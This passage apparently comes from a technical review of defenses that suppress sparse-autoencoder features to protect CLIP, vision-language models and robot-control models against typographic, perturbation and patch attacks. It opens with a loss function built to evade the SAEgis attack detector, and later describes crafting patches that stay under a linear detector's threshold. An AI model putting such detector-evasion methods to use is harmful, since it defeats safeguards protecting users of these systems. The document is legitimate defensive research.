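An informed attack on SAEgis would be realistic. Qwen2.5-VL is public, and the developers plan to release the autoencoders. An attacker wouldn't need the exact list of features either, since ten attacked images are enough to select a fairly good one. The remaining difficulty is that $N(x)$, like L0, has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The attacker could replace it with a smooth penalty:

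$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{attack}}(x+\delta) + c\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i\in S}\max\big(0,\ h_{i,t}(x+\delta)-\theta_t(x+\delta)+m\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the model responds to the image as the attacker wants, and $h_{i,t}$ is the value of feature $i$ on token $t$ before the TopK step. The cutoff $\theta_t$ is the 64th largest such value on token $t$, $m$ is a small margin, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes listed features just below the cutoff, where they no longer count toward $N$. The attacker only has to suppress enough of them to bring $N$ under the threshold.

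This experiment would also help show whether the attack needs the listed features. If it still worked with most of them switched off, they would be by-products of the usual attacks. If it consistently failed, even with a well-tuned loss and a larger budget, it would probably depend on them, and suppressing them might protect the model.

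## Suppressing features for written words and adversarial patches

The features that SAEgis counts may respond to an attack without contributing to the model's wrong answer. To find out whether a feature contributes, an experimenter can switch it off and see whether the right answer comes back. If $F$ is the set of features to suppress, the edited activation vector is

$$v' = v - \sum_{j\in F} a_j(x)\,d_j.$$

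This test needs controls. Suppressing a feature may do nothing if other features carry the same information, and suppressing many at once may change the classifier's answer just by damaging the activations. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a model that classifies photographs of aircraft. Sharma suppressed eight features with recognizable subjects, such as cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings, and compared the results with suppressing random features and with passing the activations through the autoencoder unedited. The images that most strongly activated one of the eight, a feature mostly for landing gear, were all of Boeing 737s. Suppressing the eight features barely changed the classifier's output and never changed its answer, even on the images that activated them most. A feature can therefore be meaningful and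 closely tied to one class even though the classifier hardly depends on it.

### Written words in CLIP

A typographic attack puts a misleading word on an image. CLIP is easy to fool this way because it classifies an image by turning each class name into a caption, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and picking the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image's vector. If someone writes "tiger" on a picture of a cat, the caption for tigers may become the best match.

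Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to prevent this with a dictionary of 49,152 features for CLIP's last layer. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, made copies with misleading words on them, and compared the two sets. They selected every feature whose average activation was higher on the copies by more than a threshold $\tau$:

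$$F = \big\{\,j : \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[a_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{plain}}[a_j] + \tau\,\big\}.$$

To catch text features that this comparison missed, they also added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above $\lambda$ with a selected one. With $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the final set had 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, and they set all of them to zero.

A cosine of 0.2 is far above chance, since random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04. But it still means an angle of 78 degrees, which is close to perpendicular, so some of the 495 features may have little to do with text. Joseph and colleagues don't report how many they added this way.

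They tested the defense on three sets of images with misleading words. The table also includes Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains an extra token to put before the class name in each caption. It changes only the caption side of CLIP, so it can run alongside feature suppression.

| Defense | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
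| Feature suppression | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points, a small loss compared with the 25-point gain on the Disentangling set, though the gains on the other two sets were only 6 and 4 points. The paper claims the best result so far on PAINT, but its lead over Defense-Prefix is one point. PAINT seems to contain about 110 photographs, judging by the accuracies that *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports for it, so one point is about one photograph.

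Joseph and colleagues don't report a random-feature control for typographic attacks, but they do for a similar experiment with celebrity faces. CLIP partly used hair color to guess gender, so they suppressed features for blond hair. In the group where CLIP did worst, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers. It reached 86.7% when they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4 points. With the same allowance, it never exceeded 78.9% when they suppressed random features, or 80.6% when they suppressed CLIP's own neurons. The choice of features clearly mattered for the faces, and it probably mattered for text too.

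### A correct feature and a wrong answer

A text feature responds to large, noticeable letters, so people can easily see what activates it, and it does not need invisible detail. It fires correctly on the picture of the cat, because the word is there. The mistake is in the link between the feature and the class, as with the traffic light pasted next to a bee.

It may not even be a mistake by the standard of CLIP's training. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, as on a book cover or a shop sign, so a written word is good evidence about the caption. It becomes misleading when someone uses CLIP to name the object. A dictionary with no brittle features at all could therefore still contain features that cause errors. (Text features may also be brittle. Nobody seems to have tested whether a change too small to see can activate them on a picture without text.)

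Suppressing these features impairs a model's ability to read, which ImageNet accuracy mostly doesn't measure because few ImageNet classes depend on reading. A model that has to tell two brands of medicine apart may need to read the label. Hufe and colleagues recommend their defense only for applications where manipulated text is a bigger risk than losing the ability to read.

### How many features can steer CLIP

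Joseph and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they raised one feature at a time. They set its activation to a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. If $P_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ for image $i$ before the change and $\tilde P_i(w)$ the probability after it, the steerability of feature $f$ is in effect

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde P_i(w)-P_i(w)\big)^2.$$

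If the feature moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words that had almost none before, the score is about $1/n$. Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if its score was above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than about ten words. In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features met this threshold. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features did, and about 100 of those put nearly all the probability on one concept. One feature moved the probability onto "dragon", while another spread it over words related to helicopters, such as "aviation" and "rescue".

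CLIP's neurons are steerable at a similar rate to the features, but there are far fewer of them. In samples containing a quarter of each, features gave access to about 550 words and neurons to about 50. The feature sample was 64 times as large, though, so the average neuron gave access to more words than the average feature.

The other 85 to 90% of features may still be useful. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may work only in combination with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. The test also uses an activation of 150, the level beyond which nothing more changed, and ordinary photographs may never produce a value that high. It doesn't measure how hard it is to raise a feature's activation by changing pixels. A feature that was both steerable and brittle would give an attacker a direct way to produce a chosen answer.

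### Heads and connections that carry text

Other defenses act on the parts of CLIP that move information about text. These include attention heads, parallel units within each transformer layer that copy information between positions in the image. Hufe and colleagues found that information about the written word appears abruptly in the CLS token in the second half of the network, while information about the object builds up gradually. They looked for heads that attend to patches with text and blocked them from writing to the CLS token, stopping before accuracy on clean images fell by a full point. Blocking at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on the three test sets by 9 to 31 points. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, written words lowered accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22 points, and blocking the heads restored up to 19.

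Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, went down to single connections. Their April 2026 method treats the network as a graph in which each head or other block passes its output to later ones. For pairs of images with and without a word, they replaced what one connection carried with its value from the image without the word. If this barely affected the score of the written word, they discarded the connection. The ones left over form a circuit. For each component $j$ in the circuit, they averaged the difference between activations with and without text to get a direction $v_j$, and then removed part of it from the activations $h$:

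$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0, c)\,v_j, \qquad c = \frac{h\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}.$$

| Text used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 39.1% → 2.8% |
| Many small words | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 39.4% → 1.6% |
| Words along the border | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 39.5% → 3.1% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the strength $\alpha$ at which attack success fell by 90%, so the last column is less impressive than it looks. The accuracy that remained at that strength is more informative. Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit didn't have the same effect, so the attack does work through the circuits.

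The figures before steering are also oddly similar across the three rows. For example, the word "consomme" has a success rate of about 19% in all three, although the paper elsewhere reports 20% for large text, 56% for small text and 41% for text along the border. All three defenses may have been tested on large text. If so, that would count in the method's favor, because a circuit found with one layout would work on another.

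This is hard to rank against feature suppression because the two studies used different CLIP models and test images. Joseph and colleagues used one set of features for every word, whereas Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for 13 individual words that worked well as attacks. They seem to have tested each circuit on its own word, which a defender wouldn't normally know in advance.

Two papers from one group suggest that a dictionary isn't essential for this kind of defense. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a sparse dictionary on each head and scored how strongly its features depended on patches with text. It then stopped the highest-scoring heads from passing on information from the patches. A few months earlier, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*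 (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had used the same kind of score with random directions in place of learned features. Averaged over the same five CLIP models, the dictionary version reached 70.8% on RTA-100, 75.8% on Disentangling and 71.6% on PAINT, while the version with random directions reached 71.7%, 78.7% and 74.7%. Their accuracy on clean images was almost the same.

Blocking heads helps less in models that answer questions about images, because they use all the image patches rather than just a CLS token. With random directions, gains averaged 1.0 to 1.7 points for versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 and were close to zero for InternVL3.5.

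Hufe and colleagues say they couldn't test attackers who know the defense, because gradient descent can't optimize a written word. That isn't a strong reason, since an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions. In tests by Żukowska and colleagues, a written word's success rate against the undefended model ranged from 0% for "projectile" to 84% for "orange".

### Patches that disrupt robots

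An adversarial patch is a small printed or pasted pattern whose pixels an attacker can change by any amount, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. *Detect and Suppress* (October 2026) studies patches against models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers tested two such models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, on ten simulated tasks. For each model they optimized one patch to push the robot's actions away from the correct ones.

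They trained small TopK autoencoders on activations from runs without a patch. They then switched the patch on and off during ten other runs and looked for the feature whose activation followed the patch most consistently. The defense subtracts 20 to 30% of this one feature's contribution, and only when a separate linear classifier detects a patch in the model's activations. The table shows the share of 500 attempts in which the robot completed its task. In the attacked runs, the patch appeared 3 or 10 times, for ten frames each time.

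| Model and defense | No patch | 3 appearances | 10 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 54.4% | 46.8% | 26.0% |
| π0.5, suppression when detected | 54.6% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| π0.5, constant suppression | 35.2% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| SmolVLA, none | 41.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| SmolVLA, suppression when detected | 36.6% | 19.6% | 7.6% |
| SmolVLA, constant suppression | 19.0% | 18.4% | 4.8% |

With 500 attempts per condition, chance could produce a difference of about 6 points for π0.5. Its gain from 26.0% to 32.4% just exceeds that, and the other three gains could easily be noise. When the patch stayed in view throughout, suppression slightly lowered success, from 12.4% to 9.0% for π0.5. So the feature probably accounts for only part of the error, and the robot may need frames without a patch to recover.

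The constant suppression rows show that the robot needs the feature for its normal work, so the detector matters. Liu and colleagues found the same with CLIP's text heads. When their dictionary-based defense suppressed a head only if its output was unusually large, their largest model's worst loss on clean images fell from 2.9 points to 0.4.

A much simpler patch, a picture of a robot gripper that wasn't optimized against the model, reduced π0.5's success more. Success fell to 30.4% with 3 appearances and 4.4% with 10. The defense worked well here, raising those rates to 46.4% and 33.6%, but constant suppression reduced success to zero. One plausible explanation is that the model misidentifies the picture as the robot's own gripper, and that the suppressed feature helps it track the real one. If so, this is another meaningful feature that causes errors, but the paper doesn't report what the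 feature responds to on ordinary images.

Suppressing the selected feature helped π0.5 more than suppressing any of the random features tried, but suppressing some of the random features also helped.

The researchers trained the detector on the same kind of patch that they used in each test, and they left unfamiliar attacks to future work. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defense. Such an attacker could optimize a patch to disrupt the robot while keeping the detector's score below its threshold, which should be fairly easy because the detector is linear. The attacker could also trigger the defense on purpose. The detector trained on optimized patches flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise, and needless suppression itself harms the robot.

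### Small changes spread over the whole image

None of these studies tried suppression against an attack that changes every pixel slightly, and it would probably work much less well there. Writing activates features that are mostly inactive on pictures without text, so a defender can set 495 of them to zero with little loss in performance. An attack like the one on LLaVA-Next changes hundreds of features with no visible theme, and the model may need many of them to process the clean image.

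The invented attack described earlier raises 400 features by 0.05 each, which adds 6 points to a target class that was 5 points behind. Returning 20 of those features to their clean values would remove only 0.3 points, and the target class would still be ahead. In practice, the defender doesn't know the clean values and has to set the features to zero. If each of the 20 had an activation of 1 before the attack, this removes 21 times as much as the attack added to them. That might stop the attack, but it would also remove real evidence from images that do show the target class.

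An attacker who knows which features are off can also work around them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* gives the best attack on a linear classifier, which raises the target's margin by $\epsilon\lVert W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)\rVert_2$. Suppose a defense deletes $k$ of the $m$ dimensions in the hidden layer, and let $P$ be the projection that does this. The best attack on the defended classifier then gains

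$$\epsilon\,\lVert W_e^\top P\,(w_t-w_s)\rVert_2.$$

If the original attack was spread evenly over all the dimensions, this is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{1-k/m}$. Deleting 20 of 768 dimensions weakens the attack by 1.3%, and halving it would require deleting 576. The margin on a clean image shrinks faster because it is a plain sum over the dimensions. If they all contribute equally, deleting 576 halves the attack but leaves a quarter of the margin, so the classifier becomes easier to fool. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide.

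Suppression might work better against attackers who don't know about it. The attacks that SAEgis detects activate many of the same features from one image to the next, and switching those features off could stop some of the attacks. To test whether the protection lasts once attackers know about it, an experimenter would have to run PGD on the model with those features already off, and compare the result with PGD on the model with the same number of random features off.
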